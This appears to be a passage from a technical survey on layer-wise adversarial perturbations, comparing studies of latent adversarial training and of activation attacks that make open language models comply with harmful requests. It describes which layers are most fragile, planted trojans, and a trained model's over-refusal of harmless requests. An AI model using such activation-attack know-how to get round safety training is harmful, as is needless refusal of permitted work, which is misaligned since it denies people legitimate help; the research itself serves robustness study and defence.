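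As in comparisons of single-layer attacks, the result depends on whether perturbation size is measured in absolute or relative terms. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the weights applied to its activations leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it doubles those activations and makes the loss half as sensitive to a change of fixed size in them. Rescaling the first of the three layers above in this way changes the gains to 1.5, 2 and 1, and the shares to 31%, 55% and 14%. The second layer now gets the largest share, although the network's outputs are the same. Limiting the relative change at each layer avoids this problem.

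Scale matters in practice when the perturbations act on weights. Haas, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *µP2* that in very wide networks, SAM with one L2 budget shared by all layers either becomes unstable or has no lasting effect on any layer before the last, however the radius scales with width. The changes to the earlier weights are too small relative to the weights themselves. In a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, SAM behaved the same when they perturbed only the last layer as when they perturbed every layer. They solved the problem by scaling each layer's perturbation separately.

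### Layers with limits

Now suppose that each layer can take only a limited amount of useful perturbation, and that the sizes themselves, instead of their squares, add up to the budget B. The attacker's problem is to

maximise Σ_l b_l G_l subject to Σ_l b_l ≤ B and 0 ≤ b_l ≤ c_l,

where c_l is the limit at layer l. The best strategy is to fill the layer with the highest gain, then the next highest, and so on. With gains of 3, 2 and 1 and limits of 1, 2 and 4, the budget divides as follows:

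| Budget B | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average depth of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |

The first layer's share of the budget falls from 100% to 50% and then to 20% as the budget grows. The limits cause this entire shift, because without them the attacker would put everything into the first layer, whatever the budget's size. In the earlier threshold model, by contrast, more probes failed but the relative effect on each layer stayed the same.

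The shift is easy to see with an additive budget, but it also happens with an L2 budget. With the same gains and limits, the layers' shares of ε² stay at 64%, 29% and 7% until ε reaches about 1.25, when the first layer reaches its limit. At ε = 3, the perturbation sizes are 1, 2 and 2, so the shares are 11%, 44% and 44%.

These numbers are invented for illustration, not published findings. The example shows that limited layer capacity could make a growing attack spread to other layers, an idea Yun and colleagues suggested in their preprint and later dropped. The direction depends on the layers' gains. If the last layer had the highest gain, the attack would spread towards the input instead.

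Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, study a similar problem with pixels in place of layers. Their attacker has a shared budget that allows an average change of 4/255 per colour value, and each location in the image has its own limit, averaging 12/255. Once the most useful locations reach their limits, the attacker has to use the rest of the budget elsewhere.

Standard attacks divided this budget poorly. Shirian and Vadaei ranked locations by how strongly the correct class's score depended on them in the clean image. Across ten robust networks, standard attacks put only about 11% of the perturbation in the top tenth of locations, where an even spread would put 10%. Rewarding attacks for perturbing important locations more raised that share to 19–30% and increased their success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. Given the average limit, the top tenth could hold only about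 30% of the full budget, so these locations were probably close to their limit in some networks.

The main tests used one attack budget, so they don't show whether its division changes as the budget grows. But they show that this division may reflect the attack's search method as much as the network's weak points, which poses a practical difficulty for any experiment on layers.

### How perturbations accumulate across layers

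The simple model treats the layers as separate accounts, but a change at one layer also alters every later layer that depends on it. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, worked out the combined effect. If δ_k is the perturbation added at layer k, the total change at the last hidden layer is

Σ_k J_k δ_k + higher-order terms.

Here J_k is the Jacobian of the last hidden activation with respect to the activation at layer k, so the formula propagates each perturbation through the intervening layers and then sums the results.

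For example, let the second activation, h₂, be twice the first, and let the output be ReLU(h₂ − 3). If the clean first activation is 1, h₂ is 2 and the output is 0. Adding 0.4 to the first activation raises h₂ to 2.8, as does adding 0.8 directly to h₂, and neither change alone affects the output. Together they raise h₂ to 3.6 and the output to 0.6. The sizes don't add, since perturbations of 0.4 and 0.8 raise h₂ by 1.6 instead of 1.2, and the effects on the output don't add either.

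The first-order formula includes the doubling, because J_k accounts for it. The jump in the output comes from the ReLU, which the formula misses. Park and Lee's higher-order terms vanish only when the perturbations are small, so the L2 derivation is sound for small budgets, where each layer's gain already includes the effect of all later layers. It becomes unreliable at large budgets, where limits would matter.

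Interactions between layers can change the order in which an attacker fills them. Suppose a full perturbation at layer 1 raises the gain at layer 3 from 1 to 2.5. With a budget of 2, the division (1, 0, 1) now raises the loss by 5.5, while (1, 1, 0) raises it by 5. The attacker therefore skips layer 2, even though it has a higher gain than layer 3 in the clean network. Fixed gains measured one layer at a time can't predict this choice.

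Because perturbations accumulate across layers, activations can also change most at a layer where the attacker used none of the budget. In the ReLU example, an attacker who adds 0.4 at the first layer and nothing at the second still changes the second activation by 0.8, so a layer profile would show the larger change at the second layer.

Park and Lee used their analysis to design a fast form of adversarial training that perturbs the input and two inner layers of a WideResNet together. Each of the three has its own L-infinity limit of 8/255, so the attacker uses the full limit at each one and has no shared budget to divide. To first order, each one increases the loss by its limit multiplied by the sum of the absolute values in its gradient, so doubling all the limits doesn't change their shares of the increase.

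Robust accuracy depended heavily on which layers were perturbed during training. On CIFAR-10, perturbing the input and two early inner layers gave 47.1% robust accuracy under PGD. Perturbing two later layers instead gave 0%, and perturbing all four inner layers gave 47.3%, with somewhat lower clean accuracy. An attacker might not choose these layers, or the ones Casper and colleagues chose for training.

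### How to test for limited capacity

An experimenter could test the capacity explanation in two steps. The first is to attack each layer alone with perturbations of increasing relative size and record the loss. The initial slope of the loss curve gives the layer's gain, and a curve that flattens indicates a limit. The second is to attack all the layers together under a shared budget, use the search to divide the budget among them, and record the perturbation size at each layer for every ε.

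If the attack shifts between layers because each layer has limited capacity, the perturbation at the highest-gain layer should level off near the size at which that layer's own curve flattened. Other layers should then take a growing share of the budget as it increases. Shares that stay constant well beyond that point would be evidence against this explanation. If the shares shift while the highest-gain layer's curve is still straight, curvature or interactions between layers are more likely causes. An ordinary search may divide the budget badly, so the experimenter should start it from several different divisions and keep the result with the highest loss.

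Even a clear result would apply directly only to latent attacks. An attacker who perturbs the input chooses a single perturbation, and the network determines how much each layer changes. Limits could still affect such an attack, for example if saturated units stop passing on further change, but the attacker couldn't move the unused budget directly to another layer. They would have to find a different change to the pixels or words that affects that layer more.

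## Which layers are most sensitive in language models

When experiments perturb one layer of a language model at a time, the results differ on which layer matters most. For training a more robust model, perturbing the embeddings worked best in one study, an early layer in another and the middle layers in a third. Perturbations did the most damage about a third of the way through one model, but at the last layer of another. Differences in perturbation size may explain part of this variation, but these experiments rarely vary both the layer and the attack budget.

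### Perturbing the residual stream

If F_k is the output that layer k of a transformer adds to the residual stream h, then

h_k = h_{k−1} + F_k(h_{k−1}).

To perturb layer l, an experimenter replaces h_l with h_l + δ and lets the rest of the model run. The addition carries δ forward to every later layer, and each of those layers also computes its own output from the altered stream. After layer m, the total change is

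Δ_m = δ + Σ_{k=l+1}^{m} [F_k(h_{k−1} + Δ_{k−1}) − F_k(h_{k−1})].

The terms in the sum can reinforce the perturbation or cancel it. Suppose δ changes the stream by 2 in some direction. If each of the next three layers adds 1 in the same direction, the change grows to 5. If each adds −0.5 instead, it shrinks to 0.5. In a 32-layer model, a perturbation after layer 4 passes through 28 more layers that can amplify or shrink it, while one after layer 30 passes through only two.

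Latent adversarial training uses such perturbations in two alternating steps. First, PGD searches for the δ that raises the loss most on a training example. The developer then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite it. For example, if the model should refuse harmful requests, the perturbation pushes it towards complying, and training teaches it to refuse anyway.

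Casper and colleagues also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values, which are the vectors that attention uses to move information between tokens, but perturbing the residual stream consistently gave the best results. In addition to applying the limit ε, they clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch. If that range is −3 to 3, a value of 2 can rise by at most 1, even if ε is 10. When ε is large, the clipping restricts the perturbation more than ε does, so raising ε further changes little.

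### Layer sweeps in latent adversarial training

Casper et al. and Merzouk et al. tried perturbing different layers during training. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) did the same, but to improve accuracy from small training sets rather than to protect against attackers. The table shows where each group found perturbations most useful.

| Study | Model | Task | Size limit | Most useful layer |
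|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-large | detecting descriptions of injuries | several values of ε, plus clipping | 3 of 24 |
| Casper and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | forgetting undesirable text | several values of ε, plus clipping | 4 of 32 |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | resisting harmful requests | L2, ε = 6 in the main experiments | 8 to 16 of 36 |
| Cohen and colleagues | BERT-base | sorting bank customers' questions by topic | L-infinity, ε = 0.0001 by default | embeddings |

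The budgets in the table differ widely. BERT-base has 768 numbers per token, so an L-infinity limit of 0.0001 allows an L2 change of only about 0.003 per token, compared with a radius of 6 for Qwen3-8B. The two models' activations also differ in scale, so the ratio of these budgets doesn't show how much stronger one attack was than the other.

Casper and colleagues preferred early layers only for transformers. In the image classifier ResNet-50, they perturbed the activation after the last residual block, close to the output. Even in transformers, perturbing an early layer was only slightly better than perturbing the embeddings. They measured how much each method increased the area under a curve of the best available trade-offs between clean and robust performance. For DeBERTa, perturbing layer 3 gave an increase about 1% greater than perturbing the embeddings.

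The results for Llama-2 were mixed. Perturbing layer 4 made the model forget undesirable text at least as well as perturbing the embeddings did. Casper and colleagues had also planted trojans in the model, so that particular keywords triggered fixed nonsense responses. Perturbing layer 4 was better for removing the trojans when they trained on one dataset, but perturbing the embeddings was better when they trained on another. The best settings in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* were also at early layers.

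The Qwen3-8B experiment points to the middle of the model instead. Merzouk and colleagues trained the model to disagree with 66 statements of undesirable traits, such as "I insult people", while perturbations pushed it towards agreeing. They then measured how often it complied with harmful requests. When they perturbed one layer at a time during training, perturbing layers 8 to 16 reduced compliance most, and perturbing the embeddings or the final layers was much less effective. Perturbing five places together reached any given level of safety in fewer training steps than perturbing any single layer, but it may also have allowed a larger total perturbation.

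They suggest that the middle layers represent personality abstractly, after the model has processed the wording but before it has determined its answer. Another possible explanation is that the middle layers did best simply because the perturbation radius suited them. Activations in the residual stream usually grow with depth, so a fixed radius is large relative to the embeddings and small relative to the final layers. Perturbing the embeddings may then be too disruptive for the model to learn from, while perturbing the final layers may have too little effect for it to learn anything.

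The ranking also depends on using compliance with harmful requests as the measure. A model can comply less by refusing more requests of every kind. The trained Qwen3-8B refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, up from 53% before training. A layer could therefore rank highly partly because perturbing it makes the model refuse more requests in general.

In a separate sweep of the budget, compliance fell as ε rose, but with clearly diminishing returns beyond ε = 1. The trained model's compliance with direct requests was already close to zero, so it had little room to fall even if larger perturbations had more effect inside the model.

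### Why the BERT result favours the embeddings

Cohen and colleagues' result looks far more decisive than the others. They fine-tuned BERT-base on 1,000 questions from Banking77, a dataset with 77 topics, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Accuracy was 57.6% when they perturbed the embeddings during training, but 6.7%, 6.2% and 6.3% when they perturbed encoder layers 1, 5 and 10. They conclude that perturbing the embeddings better imitates realistic variation in language.

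However, accuracies near 6% suggest that training failed altogether, and their own budget sweep shows that a perturbation can cause this simply by being too large. In that sweep, they perturbed only the embeddings:

| ε | Accuracy with an L-infinity limit | Accuracy with an L2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 4.4% | 68.3% |
| 0.001 | 63.0% | 67.8% |
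| 0.0001 | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| 0.00001 | 67.4% | 67.4% |

Ordinary LoRA training on a tenth of the dataset, about 1,000 questions, gave 66.4%. Perturbing the embeddings therefore helped at ε = 0.0001 under the L-infinity limit, but ruined training at 0.01. Perturbing the encoder layers may also have failed because ε was too large. To show that the embeddings are the best place to perturb, Cohen and colleagues would have to compare each layer at its own best ε.

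The layer comparison probably also used different settings from the sweep. Its best result, 57.6%, is well below the 72.9% in the table and below the 66.4% for training without perturbations. If the settings were the same, these results would mean that perturbing any of these layers was worse than perturbing none.

The effect of a norm limit depends on whether it covers one token or the whole batch. The L2 limit here probably covers the whole batch, which would explain why an L-infinity limit of 0.01 ruined training while an L2 limit of 1 did not. An L-infinity limit of 0.01 permits an L2 change of only 0.28 per token. But a batch of 32 questions with 50 tokens each has about 1.2 million embedding values, and changing them all by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of about 11. Training with an L2 limit of 10 also failed, so on this reading the two columns agree.

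### Fragile layers in open models

Some sweeps measure damage directly instead of measuring the benefit of training. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, tested 12 open models with 28 to 80 layers. They added random perturbations to one layer at a time while the model answered 100 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

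They describe the perturbations as small, but by the usual measure they were as large as the activations themselves. The researchers scaled each perturbation to have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the activation. If the activation has d numbers, both vectors then have a squared norm of

d(μ² + σ²),

so the relative change is 100%. Random vectors with many dimensions are usually almost at right angles, in which case the perturbed activation is about 41% longer than the clean one and points 45 degrees away from it.

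This scaling gives every layer the same relative change, so a layer can't look fragile merely because its activations are small. But a few very large values can still distort the comparison. If 99 of an activation's 100 numbers have a size of about 1 and the last is 100, the standard deviation is about 10, so the perturbation changes the 99 smaller numbers by about ten times their size.

Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the perturbation worked 41% of the time at the most vulnerable layer, and worked at one or more layers for 96% of requests. The second rate can be high even if no layer is especially fragile, because the perturbation is tried at every layer for each request. If a perturbation worked 10% of the time at each of 28 layers, independently, it would work at one or more layers for 95% of requests. The judge can also make a mistake on each trial, and it agreed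 with human labels only 79% of the time.

Gu and colleagues built a benchmark from the successful cases and used it to locate the most vulnerable layer in six models. They then trained the models on randomly perturbed activations, perturbing each example at the layer where the perturbation had worked. The table gives success rates for the peak layer and the layers just before and after it. Layers are numbered from 0.

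| Model | Number of layers | Peak layer | Success before, at and after the peak | Peak layer after training | Success at the new peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 17 | 32%, 33%, 31% | 16 | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 9 | 57%, 60%, 53% | 7 | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 27 | 40%, 44%, none | 14 | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 14 | 20%, 36%, 30% | 19 | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 23 | 40%, 40%, 40% | 15 | 20% |
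| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 17 | 35%, 35%, 35% | 14 | 30% |

In the table, the layers next to the peak are usually almost as vulnerable as the peak itself. This supports a fragile region more than a fragile layer, although Gu and colleagues conclude that successful attacks concentrate around specific fragile layers. Four of the six peaks lie between about half and three quarters of the way through the model, one is earlier, and one is in the last layer. The two versions of Llama-3.2-3B peak eight layers apart, although they have the same design and differ only in their later training.

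Chance could account for some of these differences. When Gu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three sets of random perturbations, the success rates at the most vulnerable layer were 42%, 56% and 65%. If the highest rate varies this much, the layer where it occurs may vary too, especially when neighbouring layers have nearly equal rates.

Random perturbations can also understate what an attacker could do at a given layer. When Gu and colleagues used gradients to choose the direction and kept the same scaling, the peak success rate rose from 41% to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 45% to 74% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 69% to 64%. A layer that withstands random perturbations may still be sensitive to a few directions.

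### Why the best layer for training may differ

A highly vulnerable layer can still be a poor place to apply perturbations during training. A latent perturbation is useful for training if it resembles a real attack's effect on the network's activations, but the most damaging perturbation at a layer may be unlike anything a prompt could cause.

Only layers after the perturbed one can learn to cancel the perturbation, so perturbing an early layer lets more of the model learn to do so. Earlier layers run before the perturbation is added and can't detect it. But if its absolute size is capped, they can reduce its relative size by making their activations larger. The model would then resist latent attacks of that size without necessarily becoming any safer against adversarial prompts.

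A highly vulnerable layer may be too vulnerable to train on. If a perturbation destroys the information the model needs to answer correctly, adjusting the later layers cannot restore it. Training can then only teach the model to guess, which would fit the low accuracies in the BERT experiment. The same layer might be useful for training at a smaller ε.

Gu and colleagues found that protecting fragile layers doesn't always protect against harmful prompts. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, training lowered the peak success rate of latent perturbations from 33% to 20%. But without any perturbation, the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts hardly changed, going from 42.9% to 42.1% on one test set and from 20.2% to 20.1% on another. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the same training lowered both rates. The peak success rate fell from 36% to 13%, and the share of unsafe answers fell from 7.4%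 to 1.9% on the first test set and from 62.8% to 15.7% on the second.

The most vulnerable layer also moved during training, by one to 13 layers. In five of the six models it moved towards the input. Because the peaks are so flat, part of the movement may be chance, but a developer who trains against the most vulnerable layer should expect another to become the most vulnerable.

### Changing one layer or several

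Later layers can undo a change made at a single layer. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) observed this in Llama-2-7B-Chat (*Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*). They trained linear probes at every layer to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then altered activations so that the probes classified harmful requests as harmless.

The probes' accuracy on new requests passed 95% at layer 10 or 11 and exceeded 98% in the last layers. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests was also easier to learn in later layers. Across five runs, probes trained on just one request of each kind reached 61% to 87% accuracy at layer 10 and 94% to 97% at layer 20. Probes on Alpaca, a model without safety training, were much less accurate.

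Xu and colleagues changed layers 0, 10, 20 and 30 separately. Changes at layers 10, 20 and 30 made the model refuse less often, but those at layer 0 did not. A probe supplied the direction of each change. At layer 0 the probe couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of request apart, so its direction had little to do with safety. A change in another direction might have reduced refusals, so this result doesn't show that layer 0 is robust.

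The measure of refusal was also crude. It counted any answer without phrases such as "I cannot" as a successful attack. Xu and colleagues point out that this would include answers that a large perturbation had turned into nonsense.

When Xu and colleagues changed only layer 10, the probe at that layer classified the request as harmless, but the estimated probability of harm rose again in the following layers. When they changed layers 10 to 13, it did not rise again. They infer that a limited number of layers jointly determine whether the model treats a request as harmful, with each layer using somewhat different information.

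The residual stream could explain this. A change at layer 10 alters one direction but may leave other evidence of harm in place. If layers 11 to 13 normally read that evidence and write it back into the altered direction, they will restore the harm signal that the change removed. Changing those layers too would remove the signal each time it returned, and the layers after 13 might not have enough evidence left to rebuild it.

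But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of changing more layers from the effect of a larger total change. Xu and colleagues made each change just large enough for the probe at that layer to classify the request as harmless, and they didn't hold the total fixed. A single larger change at layer 10 might also have lasted.

### Changes that enter through the text

An attacker who controls only the prompt can affect later layers only through the embeddings. Xu and colleagues' probes suggest that such attacks alter a model's internal assessment much less than direct changes to its activations do. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average probability of harm was still 67–72% after two kinds of text attack, but at most 10% after three kinds of activation attack. Measured by counting refusal phrases, the text attacks succeeded on 24–46% of requests and the activation attacks on 70–100%.

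However, an average of about 70% can arise in different ways. The probe might give nearly every request a probability near 70%, which would mean that successful attacks leave the model's assessment mostly intact. Or it might classify 30% of the requests as clearly harmless and the rest as clearly harmful. This second possibility would fit the success rates, and it would mean that successful text attacks change the probe's output as much as activation attacks do. Separate averages for successful and failed attacks would distinguish the two possibilities.

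A small change to the text can also greatly change the embeddings. Cohen and colleagues found that most whole-word edits moved a sentence's representation only a short distance, while many single-character edits moved it much further. This happens because a typo can break up a token. With one letter wrong, "reactivate" goes from one token to three, and the model receives embeddings that have little to do with the original word.

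Training against small perturbations of the embeddings gave almost no protection from such typos. Cohen and colleagues tested DeBERTa-v3 on identifying how two words are related. When they deleted characters from the test words, accuracy was 60.7% after ordinary training and 60.8% after training with perturbed embeddings. It rose to 65.1% when they also trained on words with character edits. Limiting the number of changed characters therefore allows very different attacks from limiting the size of the change in the embeddings, and a layer profile for one can't replace a profile for the other.

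### Layer and budget together

Most of these experiments vary either the layer or the perturbation budget ε. Merzouk and colleagues varied both in Qwen3-8B, but in separate sweeps, so their results don't show whether layers 8 to 16 would still be best at ε = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues tried seven values of ε, but only at the embeddings. Casper and colleagues chose a layer first and then trained with several values of ε. They warn that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. Fort's scaling law is based on the number of attacked dimensions, with no limit on perturbation size, and its detailed evidence comes from one depth.

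The gap matters because the best layer for training could move as ε grows even if all layers responded identically to the same relative change. In the following invented example, activations get larger with depth, and training works best when the perturbation is between 10% and 30% of the activation:

| Layer | Norm of the activation | Relative change at ε = 1 | At ε = 6 | At ε = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
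| Embeddings | 5 | 20% | 120% | 1,200% |
| Middle | 50 | 2% | 12% | 120% |
| Late | 300 | 0.3% | 2% | 20% |

In this example, the best place to perturb is the embeddings at ε = 1, the middle layer at ε = 6 and the late layer at ε = 60. Expressing ε as a share of each activation's norm would remove this shift. Such a shift could also explain why two studies with different absolute budgets recommend different layers.

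Gu and colleagues provide some evidence of how much scale matters. They compared their scaled perturbations with unscaled random noise by measuring the perplexity of the answers, which is high when a text is improbable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average perplexity was about 700 with scaled perturbations and 623,000 with unscaled noise. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 7.8 and 6.5. Unscaled noise of nearly the same absolute size made Llama's answers nonsensical but hardly affected Qwen's, probably because Qwen's activations are larger. These averages combine all layers, so they can't show which layers failed first. The Llama figures should also be read with caution, because its unperturbed answers already had an average perplexity of 886.

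In one comparison, Xu and colleagues tested different directions while varying the size of the perturbation and the layers. They found that the direction from their probes worked better than those from two earlier methods across the settings they tried. This supports their choice of direction, but it doesn't rank the layers at each perturbation size.

Gu and colleagues come closest to testing how layer and attack strength interact, if strength means the number of perturbed tokens. They perturbed one layer at every step as the model generated its answer, and compared its predictions with those of the unperturbed model at each position. For every layer they tested, the difference grew steadily with position, and therefore with the number of perturbed tokens.

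Part of that growth would occur even without further perturbation, because once the two answers contain different words, the models are continuing different texts, and this alone makes their predictions diverge. Giving both models the same text at every step would remove this effect. An experimenter could then see whether a longer series of perturbations changes the layers' order of sensitivity or only increases the damage at every layer.
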